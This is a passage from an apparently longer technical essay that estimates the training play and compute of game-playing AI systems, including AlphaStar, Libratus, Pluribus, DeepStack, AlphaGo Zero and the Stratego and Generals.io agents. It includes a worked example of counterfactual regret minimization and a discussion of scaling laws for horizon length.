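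*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that having three kinds of agent significantly increases the training computation. Only a quarter of the play in AlphaStar's training was by agents that would ever face a person, and the rest may not all have been necessary. Han and colleagues suspect that a main agent could replace its games against league exploiters with the same number against its own past versions and lose little. DeepMind's experiments don't refute this conjecture if the exploiters' play was additional to the main agents' 10 billion steps.

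Whether to count the opponents' training as part of a main agent's total depends on the purpose of the estimate. The Protoss agent learned from about 1,100 years of its own games, which is the right figure for one learner's experience. Repeating the work would require simulating all 13,400 years, or about 4,500 for each of the three finished players. Human experience is usually counted the first way, leaving out the practice of a professional's training partners even though she would be a weaker player without them.

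The exploiters also show how far an agent could get with much less play. A main exploiter restarted from the network trained on human games after at most four billion steps, or about 23 years of play. League exploiters restarted after about 47 years on average, or sooner if they won often enough. Han and colleagues point out that the league exploiters' ratings kept rising through these restarts, so each must have become strong quickly. But an exploiter needs only one strategy that works against the league, while a main agent has to withstand all such strategies.

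### What the human games contributed

Vinyals and colleagues trained the starting networks on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent, then refined them on 16,000 wins by much stronger players. The networks learned to predict each human action from what the player had seen. At ten minutes a game, the recordings contain about 18 years of play, or 37 counting each player's time separately. Imitation alone placed AlphaStar above 84 per cent of ranked players.

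The human games continued to influence training after that. Training penalized the program whenever its choices departed from the imitation network's. In some games, main agents also received a reward for following an opening or a mix of units taken from a recorded game. Without such guidance, new strategies are very hard to discover. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will play worse if it tries a few air units, and it would have to make a precise sequence of choices over thousands of steps before air units helped it.

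DeepMind measured the effect of the human data in the same small setting as before:

| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| Self-play with no human data | 149 |
| Built-in "very easy" opponent | 418 |
| Built-in "elite" opponent | 603 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then self-play | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, also guided by recorded strategies | 1,540 |

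After the equivalent of 60 years of play, the agent without human data was weaker than the easiest opponent that comes with the game. Starting from imitation of human play made the largest difference. Self-play then added only 84 points without DeepMind's penalty, and the penalty added another 380. Most of the gain from self-play in this experiment therefore depended on the penalty, which kept the agent close to human strategies while it practised.

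DeepMind wrote in October that a system without prior knowledge would have "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies in such a complex environment. The experiment supports a weaker claim, because it stopped at about a nineteenth of the training that a full agent received. It shows that 60 years of unaided play were far too few, but not whether 10,000 or a million years would have been enough. Either way, AlphaStar began its 1,100 years of play at the level of a good amateur, so that figure doesn't measure how much play it takes to learn StarCraft from nothing.

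### The level AlphaStar reached

DeepMind entered three stages of the second version in ranked online play under anonymous accounts:

| Stage | Days in the league | Years of play per agent | Ranked above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised (imitation only) | 0 | 0 | 84% of players |
| Mid | 27 | 680 | 99.5% |
| Final | 44 | 1,100 | 99.8% |

During the first 680 years of play, AlphaStar passed nearly all the players who were still ahead of it. The last 420 years made a smaller difference, which may be even smaller than it looks, because the middle version's rating was still rising when DeepMind stopped testing it over its compromised anonymity.

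All three final agents ranked above 99.8 per cent of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server, which put them in Grandmaster, the highest league. About 180 people could still have ranked above them. The final agents won 61 of their 90 games, and their ratings ranged from 5,835 with Zerg to 6,275 with Protoss. Vinyals and colleagues checked their rating method on the recent games of TLO, who had joined the project, and obtained 6,334, higher than any of the three. MaNa told DeepMind that he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses. Because the games were anonymous, opponents also couldn't study the program and exploit its habits, a limitation the paper acknowledges. AlphaStar was therefore playing at professional level, but the evidence doesn't show that it was superhuman.

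### A smaller replication

Han and colleagues trained TStarBot-X on 288 graphics processors for 33 days. They simplified the task by having it play only Zerg against Zerg, on one map and without the camera restriction. Its network had 20 million parameters, compared with AlphaStar's 139 million, and its imitation training used 309,571 recorded games.

The same training formula gives a rough count of its play. The 252 graphics processors used for learning each received 18 new steps a second, for a total of about 13 billion steps in 33 days. If the steps were as long as AlphaStar's, the agent and all its exploiters together played for about 150 years, around one-ninetieth of the total for AlphaStar's league.

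A faithful copy of DeepMind's league had failed at this scale. Giving each exploiter as many steps as DeepMind did would have taken more than ten days per round and left the league with too few opponents. With shorter rounds, the exploiters were too weak to catch up with the main agent. Within five days the league was producing very little variety.

The team made up for having less simulated play by using more human knowledge. It trained six extra starting networks on recordings of particular units or strategies, and it let some exploiters build on earlier exploiters instead of starting again. It also wrote rules for a few critical decisions, such as which building to upgrade after seeing that the enemy intends to use a certain flying unit. A person can learn this from the game's descriptions and a few matches, but a program that learns by trial and error may face the choice only once in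 thousands of steps, so it needs a huge number of games to discover what to do.

TStarBot-X beat a player from the Diamond league 5–0 after eight days of training. It later beat two players from the Master league, one step below Grandmaster, 5–0 and 4–1. Neither Master player specialised in Zerg, and the team had no access to the official ranking system, so nobody knows how much weaker than AlphaStar it was after its 150 years of play.

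## Counting what the poker programs computed

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar learned from the results of the actions they took. The leading poker programs use counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which also calculates what the other available actions would have earned, so they can compare the payoffs of many actions from one simulated hand. This works because the program plays every seat at the table. Facebook AI (2019) explains in its announcement of the program Pluribus that the software can find out how an opponent would have answered a different bet by checking its own strategy. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, name this evaluation of actions not taken as one of the features that separate CFR from the self-play methods behind the Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft II programs.

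### One hand with three possible actions

Suppose a two-player hand has reached the last betting round. The pot holds 200 chips, including the 100 the opponent just bet. The program can fold, call for 100 chips, or raise by putting in 300. It has never reached this situation before, so it gives each action a probability of one third.

In this hand the program has the better cards, and the opponent's current strategy would call a raise. Folding earns nothing from here on, calling wins the 200 chips in the pot, and raising wins 400, because the opponent puts in another 200. The average over the three probabilities is 200. The regret for each action then changes by the difference between what that action earned and the average:

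Rₜ(a) = Rₜ₋₁(a) + vₜ(a) − Σ σₜ(b)vₜ(b)

Here Rₜ(a) is the total regret for action *a* after hand *t*, vₜ(a) is what the action earned, and the sum is the average earned over all actions *b*, weighted by their current probabilities σₜ(b). Brown and Sandholm (2017), who built the program Libratus at Carnegie Mellon University, used this rule. The next time the situation comes up, the program chooses each action in proportion to its total regret and ignores actions whose total is zero or negative.

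Now suppose the program faces the same visible cards and bets again, but this time the opponent has the better hand and would still call a raise. The program can't distinguish the two cases, so it keeps one set of regrets for both.

| | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hand: chips earned | 0 | 200 | 400 |
| Regret added (average 200) | −200 | 0 | +200 |
| Probability in the second hand | 0% | 0% | 100% |
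| Second hand: chips earned | 0 | −100 | −300 |
| Regret added (average −300) | +300 | +200 | 0 |
| Total regret | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Probability in the third hand | 20% | 40% | 40% |

After two hands, the program has graded six actions. A program that received only the results of its own choices would have had two results, and might have kept raising for some time after the first hand before trying anything else.

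The number of comparisons grows quickly in a longer hand because the program also examines the decisions that would have followed each action it didn't take. If it faces up to four decisions in a row, and calling and raising both keep the hand going, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 decision points and 45 actions to grade. To grade them, the program plays out 31 different endings. A hand that ends with an early fold in real play can therefore take as much computation as one that goes to the last card.

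The 45 grades provide less information than grades from 45 separate hands would, because they are all based on the same private cards. A laboratory that funds one of three projects usually gets one grade and never learns what the other two would have produced.

In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, the average of all the strategies the program has used under CFR is guaranteed to approach a Nash equilibrium. This is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. A player who follows one of them can't lose on average, provided the players take turns in each seat. There is no such guarantee with six players, and the evidence that the method works there is that the resulting program wins.

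### Cepheus and DeepStack

*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) credits the program Cepheus with essentially solving two-player limit hold'em in 2015. In limit poker every bet has a fixed size, which keeps the game to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ decision points, depending on how one counts. A large cluster can work through all of them, and Cepheus's version of CFR did so in every iteration. An iteration of Libratus or Pluribus simulates only a single hand for each player in turn, so their iteration counts can't be compared with Cepheus's, even though the programs belong to the same family.

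No-limit hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, so no computer could visit them all even once. DeepStack, which came mainly from the University of Alberta, never computed a complete strategy. Whenever it had to act, it solved the part of the game just ahead and used a neural network to estimate the value of what would follow. Its experience is therefore best counted in solved situations. Moravčík and colleagues generated and solved 10 million random situations with four shared cards on the table, then a million with three. The three-card situations were too large to solve to the end, so the researchers used the network trained on four-card situations to estimate the values beyond a certain depth.

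The pot, the shared cards and the probabilities of each player's private cards were all random in these 11 million situations, and none was a hand that anyone had played. The value function has to estimate what every possible pair of private cards is worth to each player. With four shared cards on the table, there are 48 × 47 ÷ 2 = 1,128 such pairs, so each solution supplied 2,256 values for the two players. The training set thus contains 11 million solved situations, or about 25 billion values, but neither figure shows how many hands of poker the set is equivalent to.

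Facebook's ReBeL, from 2020, also learned a value function, but it did so by solving the situations that came up as it played against itself and training its network on the solutions. As its play improved, the situations it trained on became more relevant.

DeepStack beat 33 professionals over 44,852 hands by 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two bets that players must make before seeing their cards. Professionals consider 50 thousandths per hand a sizable margin, and a player who folds every hand loses 750. Brown and Sandholm object that these opponents didn't specialise in two-player poker and that DeepStack had not been shown to beat the best earlier programs. However, a method for finding weaknesses in a strategy won nothing from DeepStack, though it won more than 3,000 thousandths per hand from several leading programs of the older kind.

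### What the three totals for Libratus include

Libratus beat four specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em in January 2017. Published totals for its computation range from 12 to 25 million core-hours, and most of the difference seems to come from what each total includes.

Brown and Sandholm report using about 12 million core-hours. Roughly 3 million went to the "blueprint", a complete but simplified strategy computed in advance by self-play. During the match, the program used another 1.5 million for search and 1.5 million to improve the blueprint. The remaining 6 million or so include exploratory experiments from before the final runs.

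Libratus ran on a supercomputer in Pittsburgh whose machines had 28 cores each. It used only 14 cores on each machine because memory access limited its speed, and the 12 million core-hours cover only those 14. Brown and Sandholm say that including the idle cores would double their figures, which would make the total 24 million. This is very likely the origin of the 25 million in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. The magazine describes the total as computation "both during play and at night", which suggests that Libratus used it all during the match. It can't have, because even 600 machines, the most Libratus ever used, running all 28 cores for 20 days without a break would come to 600 × 28 × 480 = 8.1 million core-hours.

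The figure of 15 million core-hours is harder to explain. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) gives it as the computation Libratus used to develop its strategies. *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (February 2017) had already given the same figure for computation before the match. The university says Libratus used 1,400 cores in live play. Each game ran on 50 machines with 28 cores each, which makes 1,400, so that number, at least, includes the idle cores. Counting idle cores, the computation before the match comes to (12 − 3) × 2 = 18 million core-hours. The university may have left out some of the experiments, or it may have repeated an estimate ten months older than the paper.

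The 12 million is the best of the three totals because its source breaks it down and specifies which cores it covers. The 3 million for the blueprint is the right figure to compare with those from developers who report only their final training run.

Libratus's blueprint on its own was no stronger than older programs. It lost to Baby Tartanian8, the winner of the 2016 computer poker championship, by 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a margin of error of 15. With search during play, Libratus won by 63 thousandths, with a margin of 28. A count that excludes the search would therefore omit most of what made Libratus better than its predecessor.

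The 1.5 million core-hours for that search average 12.5 for each of the 120,000 hands. Libratus computed for 13 seconds a hand on 700 working cores, which is 2.5 core-hours, or only about a fifth of that average. The rest was presumably time when the machines were reserved while the humans thought.

The improvements Libratus made during the match show how a few human games can help a program that learns almost entirely by itself. Each day it recorded which opening bet sizes its opponents had used most often and how far they were from any size in its blueprint. It then chose three of them and computed a proper response to each overnight. The humans' bets exposed gaps in its strategy, which it filled through self-play. It did this for 20 days, using about 25,000 core-hours for each bet size.

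### How Pluribus managed with 12,400 core-hours

In 2019, Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em. Computing its blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core-hours. Brown and Sandholm put the cost at about $144, at cloud companies' rates for spare capacity. That is half the average cost of preparing Libratus for a single extra bet size.

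Libratus's 12 million core-hours would cost about $140,000 at the same rate of just over one cent per core-hour. The conversion used earlier for ordinary processors counts 2.8 million core-hours as one petaflop/s-day. At that rate, Pluribus's blueprint took about 0.004 petaflop/s-days and all the work on Libratus took about 4. Both figures are probably too high, because a program that spends its time waiting for memory does less arithmetic than the conversion assumes.

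| Core-hours | Libratus | Pluribus |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 3 million | 12,400 |
| Search during the match | 1.5 million | Up to about 1,600 |
| Improvements during the match | 1.5 million | None |
| Total of these | 6 million | About 14,000 |
| Other work, including experiments | 6 million | Not given |

The estimate of 1,600 core-hours for Pluribus's search assumes 20 seconds a hand on 28 cores for the 10,000 hands it played against five professionals. Hands take 20 seconds on average when six copies of Pluribus play one another, so the single copy that played the professionals probably needed much less time.

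The blueprints differ by a factor of about 240, and the totals that include search by about 430. Comparing the university's 15 million with 12,400 gives a factor of 1,200, but the first figure probably includes experiments and idle cores, while the second covers only a single final run. Pluribus also had earlier versions, and Brown and Sandholm chose its bet sizes by hand after looking at which ones those versions tended to use.

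Much of the saving came from abstraction, which shrinks the game by treating similar situations as the same. A program might consider bets of $100 and $200 but nothing in between, and use one strategy for both a nine-high straight and a ten-high straight. Libratus's blueprint sorted the 2.4 billion different combinations of cards in the last betting round into 1.25 million groups, averaging roughly 1,900 combinations each. Pluribus's blueprint used 200 groups, averaging about 12 million combinations each.

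Brown and Sandholm (2019) report in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that the program encountered about 414 million action sequences during training. If it stored one regret per sequence for each of the 200 groups, it had to learn about 83 billion regrets. At four bytes each, these would take up about 330 gigabytes, which is consistent with the reported memory use of less than 512 gigabytes.

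Such a crude strategy would lose to a good player if Pluribus followed it throughout. Pluribus relies on it mainly in the first betting round, where there are only 169 different starting hands and no need to group them. From the second round on, it searches for a better strategy for the situation it faces, treating every hand in the current round separately and considering between 100 and 2,000 sequences of actions.

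Libratus had also searched during play, but always to the end of the hand, so it usually waited until the third of the four betting rounds to start. With six players, searching to the end from the second round would probably be infeasible. Pluribus often stops searching before the end of the hand and estimates what will happen afterwards.

Stopping a search early is harder in poker than in chess, because the value of a position depends on how the opponents will play afterwards, and they can change their strategy. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program is built on the assumption that its opponent will always choose each option a third of the time. Always playing rock then scores as well as any other strategy, even though an opponent could beat it by switching to paper. Pluribus guards against this by letting every player, itself included, choose among four ways of playing the rest of the hand: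 the blueprint, and three versions of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising. An unbalanced strategy then does badly in the search, because one of the four will exploit it.

Brown and Sandholm estimate that this depth-limited search cut the computation and memory needed for six-player poker by "probably at least five orders of magnitude" compared with playing without it. Pluribus's blueprint took only 240 times less computation than Libratus's, but that comparison is between different games, since Libratus had a single opponent.

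Pluribus also learned faster. Early in training the strategies are nearly random, and ordinary CFR keeps counting the regrets from those hands for a long time. Pluribus gave those regrets less weight, which its developers think made learning about three times as fast. They attribute another factor of two to changes in how it skips actions with very bad records, which it does in 95 per cent of iterations. Together these make a factor of six, so most of the difference from Libratus must come from using a much cruder blueprint, which was possible because the search during play could make up for it.

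Hands also matter little as a unit in the published settings for Pluribus, which schedule training in minutes. The skipping starts after 200 minutes, the extra discounting stops after 400, and after 800 the program saves its strategy every 200 minutes.

### How many hands it takes to establish a lead

In the match, Libratus won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 120,000 hands. A lead this large would occur by chance about once in 5,000 such matches between equal players. The lead was therefore roughly 3.6 standard errors, which makes the standard error about 40 thousandths of a big blind. Multiplying that by the square root of 120,000 gives the typical variation from luck in a single hand, about 14 big blinds, which is nearly a hundred times Libratus's average advantage.

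From this figure one can work out how many hands a match needs:

n = (2.8 × s ÷ d)²

where s is the variation in a single hand and d the true difference in skill. The 2.8 gives the better player an 80 per cent chance of a lead that passes the usual 5 per cent test of significance. The formula treats hands as independent, which is only roughly true, since both sides adapted during the match.

| True edge, in thousandths of a big blind per hand | Hands needed in Libratus's match | Hands needed by Pluribus against five professionals, after removing luck |
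|---|---|---|
| 147 | 71,000 | 2,300 |
| 100 | 154,000 | 4,900 |
| 50 | 615,000 | 20,000 |
| 25 | 2.5 million | 78,000 |
| 10 | 15 million | 490,000 |

Halving the edge quadruples the number of hands needed to establish it. Libratus could probably have established its lead in about 71,000 hands, but nobody knew beforehand how large the lead would be. An edge of 50 thousandths of a big blind per hand, which would please a professional, would have taken the same four players more than 100 days to establish at the match's pace of 6,000 hands a day. The formula is also consistent with the 2015 result, when professionals beat an earlier program, Claudico, by 91 thousandths over 80,000 hands. With the same variation, that lead is 1.8 standard errors, just short of statistical significance.

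Libratus's match used several measures to reduce the effect of luck. When one human was dealt a hand against the program, the program was dealt the same hand against another human. When both players had bet everything before the last card, they split the pot according to their average results over all the cards that could still come. DeepStack's raw results, without these measures, varied by up to 26 big blinds a hand.

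The last column of the table reflects a stronger correction, AIVAT, which researchers apply after the match. When a player gets strong cards, AIVAT subtracts roughly what those cards are worth. It also uses the program's known probabilities to work out how the program would have done with its other possible hands and choices. Poor estimates of these values leave more noise in the result but don't bias it. In DeepStack's match, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 85 per cent. The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so the same conclusion takes 1 ÷ 0.15² ≈ 44 times fewer hands. *Let's Read*, a commentary on the Pluribus paper, quotes this figure from AIVAT's developers.

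AIVAT reduced the number of hands needed to evaluate Pluribus by a factor of only about nine. It can't correct for the humans' decisions, because nobody knows how likely they were to choose each action, and humans make most of the decisions at a table with five of them.

Even with this help, the evidence is weaker for Pluribus than for Libratus. Playing five professionals at a time, Pluribus won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 10,000 hands, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. Brown and Sandholm used a one-sided test, which checks only whether Pluribus was better, and the result was significant (p = 0.028). A two-sided test, which also checks whether it was worse, would have given p = 0.056, just missing the usual threshold of 0.05. If the true edge was 48 thousandths, a match of this length would have detected it only about six times in ten.

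The professionals played 13 more hands than planned. Brown and Sandholm left these out of the analysis, but report that including them would have raised the average over ten thousand hands by 7 per cent, from 47.7 to 50.9. The extra hands probably explain why Facebook AI gives a slightly lower p-value of 0.021.

In a separate experiment, professionals each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best in the world at this form of poker, lost by 5 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 10 thousandths, so he could easily have been the better player. Detecting a true difference of 5 thousandths would take roughly 160,000 hands.

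A program that learned only from the results of its own actions would face the same problem in training. Suppose calling is better than folding by 50 thousandths of a big blind in some situation, and results vary as much as they did in Libratus's match. If the program tried each action in separate hands, it would need about 1.2 million hands of each to establish the difference, twice the number in the table, because both averages are uncertain. CFR compares the two actions on the same deal, so much of the luck cancels out. The better action still depends on the opponent's hidden cards, as the two hands in the first example show, so the program has to encounter the situation many times before its regrets reflect how often each action does better.

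## What hidden information and longer games each added

Poker hides cards, but a hand ends after a few decisions, while Dota 2 and StarCraft II hide most of the map and take thousands of decisions. TD-Gammon, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero played games in which both players see everything, so they provide the baseline needed to work out how much simulated play hidden information and longer games each added.

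Gerald Tesauro of IBM wrote TD-Gammon, which learned backgammon by playing itself. Backgammon uses dice but has no hidden information. In his 1995 account, *Temporal difference learning and TD-Gammon*, the strongest version had played 1.5 million games and was nearly as good as the best human players. At about 55 moves a game, that is roughly 80 million decisions.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go from scratch, starting with random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A longer run with a larger network took 40 days and 29 million games. AlphaZero (2018) applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi and Go, and its chess training took nine hours and 44 million games. Berner and colleagues put a typical game at 150 moves for Go and 80 for chess, so AlphaGo Zero's longer run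 involved about 4.4 billion decisions and AlphaZero's chess training about 3.5 billion.

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero searched before every move, in training as well as in matches. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations from each position and then trained its network to imitate the search's choice, so the network had a better move to copy at every turn as well as the game's eventual result to learn from. OpenAI's 2018 analysis put AlphaGo Zero at about 300,000 times the computation of AlexNet, which used 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. That makes about 1,700 petaflop/s-days, or 3.5 × 10¹³ operations per decision, compared with 7 × 10⁹ for the learning in OpenAI's Rerun. AlphaZero generated its chess games on 5,000 of Google's first processors for neural networks, each with a peak of 92 trillion operations a second. At 33 per cent utilisation, nine hours of that comes to 57 petaflop/s-days.

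### All the systems in one table

The table adds DeepNash and Ataraxos, which play the board game Stratego, and an agent for the online strategy game Generals.io. The rest of this section describes these three programs. A dash means no usable figure exists.

| System | What is hidden | Decisions per game | Games | Time steps | Petaflop/s-days | Human games | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
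| TD-Gammon | Nothing | 55 | 1.5 million | 8 × 10⁷ | – | None | Near the best humans |
| AlphaGo Zero | Nothing | 150 | 29 million | 4 × 10⁹ | 1,700 | None | Superhuman |
| AlphaZero, chess | Nothing | 80 | 44 million | 4 × 10⁹ | 57 | None | Superhuman |
| Pluribus, blueprint | Two cards per opponent | A few | – | – | 0.004 | None | Beat professionals, with search |
| DeepNash | 40 pieces | – | About 5 billion | – | – | None | Expert |
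| Ataraxos | 40 pieces | 1,280 | 163 million | 2 × 10¹¹ | 37 | None | Superhuman |
| Generals.io agent | Most of the map | 730 | Up to 150 million | Up to 10¹¹ | 9 | None | Superhuman |
| AlphaStar, one agent | Most of the map | 1,600 | 59 million | 10¹¹ | 100 | 971,000 | Professional |
| AlphaStar, whole league | Most of the map | 1,600 | 700 million | 10¹² | 1,200 | 971,000 | Professional |
| Rerun | Most of the map | 20,000 | 87 million | 2 × 10¹² | 150 | Almost none | Above OpenAI Five |
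| OpenAI Five | Most of the map | 20,000 | 530 million | 10¹³ | 770 | Almost none | Beat the world champions |

The compute column covers only learning for OpenAI Five, Rerun and AlphaStar. For the other systems it also includes the computation spent on playing, which was nearly all of the total for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. The board game rows count both players' moves, so a twofold difference between rows is not worth explaining.

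After AlphaGo Zero, the number of games rose much less than the number of time steps. Rerun played three times as many games as AlphaGo Zero, with 400 times as many time steps. A single AlphaStar agent played twice as many games as AlphaGo Zero, with 22 times as many time steps. Even with all its redesigns, OpenAI Five played only 18 times as many games as AlphaGo Zero but made 2,500 times as many decisions.

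Simulated time shows no steady rise across these programs, because a game of Go takes a person about as long as a game of Dota 2. If a game of Go or chess takes people an hour, AlphaGo Zero's 29 million games of Go amount to 3,300 years of play, and AlphaZero's chess games to 5,000 years. Rerun played 7,400 years and an AlphaStar agent about 1,100. Ataraxos, at three seconds a move, played nearly 20,000 years. The enormous step counts come largely from how finely the designers divided the time. OpenAI Five chose an action 7.5 times a second, and acting on every frame would have quadrupled its step count for the same games.

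The time-step column is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. Decisions in Dota 2 come an eighth of a second apart, so the situation barely changes from one to the next, whereas two consecutive moves in Go can change the strategic situation across the whole board.

### Hidden information in short games

Hidden information changes what a program has to learn. In poker, unlike in chess, the value of a move depends on what the player would have done in other situations. For example, the value of betting big with strong cards depends on how often the player would make the same bet with weak ones. If she never would, her opponents will fold whenever she bets big, and her strong cards will win very little.

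Because of this, self-play in poker can cycle through the same strategies, as it can in StarCraft II. One player bluffs more, the other calls more, bluffing stops being profitable, and so on.

Hidden information alone doesn't make vast amounts of play necessary. Computing Pluribus's blueprint strategy took about 1/400,000 of the computation that AlphaGo Zero used for Go, where nothing is hidden.

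Poker has two advantages, though, because hands are short and each player has only 1,326 possible pairs of cards. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that the best methods for hidden information reformulate the game in terms of what all the players can see, and that the computation this takes grows with the number of things that could be hidden. A program can list 1,326 pairs of cards, but not the more than 10³³ possible arrangements of pieces in Stratego.

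### Hidden information in long games

Stratego is a board wargame in which each player arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank is hidden from the opponent until it fights. Games are also long, averaging about 1,280 moves in Ataraxos's training, counting both sides (208 billion moves over 163 million games).

DeepMind's program DeepNash learned Stratego by self-play in 2022. Its developers, Perolat and colleagues, reported that it ranked among the top three players on the online platform Gravon. Sokota and colleagues don't accept that this ranking puts it at the level of the top human players. Their own program, Ataraxos, won 15, drew four and lost one of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses in the program, which didn't adapt to him.

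Ataraxos trained for a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors. Each has a peak of about a quadrillion operations a second, so at 33 per cent utilisation the main run used 37 petaflop/s-days. The network that guesses the opponent's hidden pieces added about five more. The main run needed roughly 1/30 of DeepNash's games, 1/100 of its training examples and 1/500 of its computing cost. The table's figure of five billion games for DeepNash comes from multiplying the main run's 163 million games by 30.

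The three ratios measure different savings. Ataraxos needed thirty times fewer games, which means it learned more from each one. It also used about a third as many examples per game, because it trained only on moves that turned out clearly better or worse than its value function had predicted. The remaining 17-fold difference in cost per game came from running the simulator on the graphics processors themselves, from whatever DeepNash spent on a heavier set-up, and presumably from newer hardware.

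Most of the learning gain seems to come from how Ataraxos avoids cycling between strategies. Early in training it takes large learning steps but is pulled strongly towards random play, which stops any one strategy from taking over. Both the steps and the pull shrink later. Sokota and colleagues found that reducing the pull too fast brought quick early gains but then left the program predictable and unable to improve, while reducing it too slowly left the program weak.

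Both programs played Stratego by the same rules, so the amount of hidden information and the length of the games were the same. Yet the stronger program trained on one-thirtieth as many games as the other. AlphaGo Zero and Rerun differed only threefold in the number of games they trained on, although the games they play have almost nothing in common.

Generals.io is a second example of a long game with hidden information in which training took little computing power. Each player starts from a base on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells, sees only the cells next to their own territory, and wins by capturing the other's base. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for seven days on four graphics processors. The agent then came first in all ten weekly rankings of a two-month trial and beat the two strongest humans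 by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

The paper doesn't give the total number of games, but the hardware limits it. If the four processors were H200s, like those in the smaller experiments, and ran at a third of their peak speed, they did about 8 × 10²⁰ operations in total. The network has 15.35 million adjustable numbers and applies most of them to each of about 67 pieces of input, so one evaluation takes around 2 × 10⁹ operations. Each turn needs one evaluation per player. Learning adds about three-quarters as much computation again, since the agent trains on a quarter of its data. That allows about 10¹¹ turns, or about 150 million games of the average length of 730 turns. Small networks rarely reach a third of peak speed, so the true number may be several times lower.

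Unlike AlphaStar, the Generals.io agent had no league and always trained against its latest version. For matches, Straka and colleagues used an average of the network's settings over roughly the last thousand rounds of training, which may preserve responses to opponents that the newest version no longer meets. From round 4,000 onwards, the averaged version led the newest by 65 Elo points on average, or about 59 wins in 100. It is unknown whether averaging could have replaced the league in StarCraft II, since Generals.io has far fewer kinds of unit and strategy. But the result suggests that later developers might need less play than the 13,400 years in AlphaStar's league.

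### How the data requirement grows with the horizon

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, directly studied how much more training a longer horizon requires. They trained networks of many sizes on several tasks, including three simple video games and a one-against-one version of Dota 2, to see how skill depends on network size and the amount of play.

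A game's score is an awkward measure for this, because it may be easy to go from 5 points to 10 and hard to go from 10 to 11. Hilton and colleagues therefore replaced the score with "intrinsic performance", the least computation that any network in the family needs to reach that score. Their formula is

I^(−β) = (N_c ÷ N)^(α_N) + (E_c ÷ E)^(α_E)

Here I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of adjustable numbers in the network, and E is the number of time steps of play. The other symbols are constants fitted separately for each task. The first term on the right is the handicap from too small a network, and the second is the handicap from too little play. Once one term is much larger than the other, reducing the smaller one hardly helps.

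For a given budget there is a best way to divide the computation between a larger network and more play. If C is the budget, the best network size grows as

N ∝ C^(1 ÷ (1 + α_N ÷ α_E))

This exponent was about 0.76 for Dota 2, between 0.40 and 0.65 for the video games, and between 0.66 and 0.80 for a task with handwritten digits. The researchers warn against taking these values literally, partly because they didn't retune the learning rate for every budget. They think careful measurement might give about 0.5 everywhere.

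The digit task isolates the horizon. At each time step the network sees a random handwritten digit and gets a reward of 1 for naming it correctly. The next digit has nothing to do with the answer, so an ideal learner would consider only the immediate reward. Hilton and colleagues deliberately made their learner credit each answer with later rewards as well, discounted by

γ = 1 − 2 ÷ (h + 1)

where h is the horizon. They varied h from 1 to 256. At h = 1, γ is zero and each answer gets credit only for its own reward. At h = 256, γ is 0.992, and the reward for one answer is mixed up with the luck and skill of hundreds of others. The task is exactly as hard as before, but the feedback is noisier.

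Their mathematical analysis predicts how much noisier. The random variation in each adjustment to the network is approximately

Σ + Π(h + 1/h − 2)

where Σ is the variation that the task itself causes and Π measures the variation from crediting the wrong answers. At h = 1 the bracket is zero. At h = 16 it is 14, and at h = 256 it is 254, so for long horizons it grows almost exactly in step with h. A learner can offset c times as much variation by averaging over c times as much data. The number of time steps needed to reach a fixed skill should then be

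E(h) = a + bh

a fixed cost for the task plus a cost proportional to the horizon.

The experiments mostly agreed. The number of time steps needed to reach 99 per cent accuracy grew roughly linearly with the horizon length h, though the fit was worse for short horizons and large networks. At very short horizons, the number fell slightly as h grew, which the researchers attribute to poorly chosen settings.

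Lengthening the horizon mostly changed the scaling law's coefficient and had little effect on its exponent. Suppose a network ten times as large is best trained on four times as much data at a short horizon. At a long horizon, both networks might need 50 times as much data, but the larger one would still need four times as much as the smaller. The exponent fell somewhat at long horizons, but the larger networks there hadn't trained long enough for it to be measured properly.

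The straight line has a useful consequence for counting games. If a game lasts L time steps and the horizon covers the whole game, so that h = L, the number of games needed is

E ÷ L = a ÷ L + b

which approaches the constant b as games get longer. Under these assumptions a longer game needs more time steps but no more games. That matches the pattern in the table, where the game counts of the strong programs from AlphaGo Zero on mostly lie between 29 million and 530 million while the length of a game varies 250-fold. I would treat this as a partial explanation at best, because the budgets and methods behind those counts also differ, and DeepNash lies far outside the range.

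The longer horizon also can't explain the whole increase in time steps. Rerun's horizon was 1,350 time steps at first and later 2,700, or about nine and 18 times the length of a game of Go. Multiplying AlphaGo Zero's 4.4 billion decisions by 18 gives about 80 billion, and Rerun used more than 20 times that. AlphaGo Zero's search gave it much better feedback on each move, which may be enough to explain the remaining difference.

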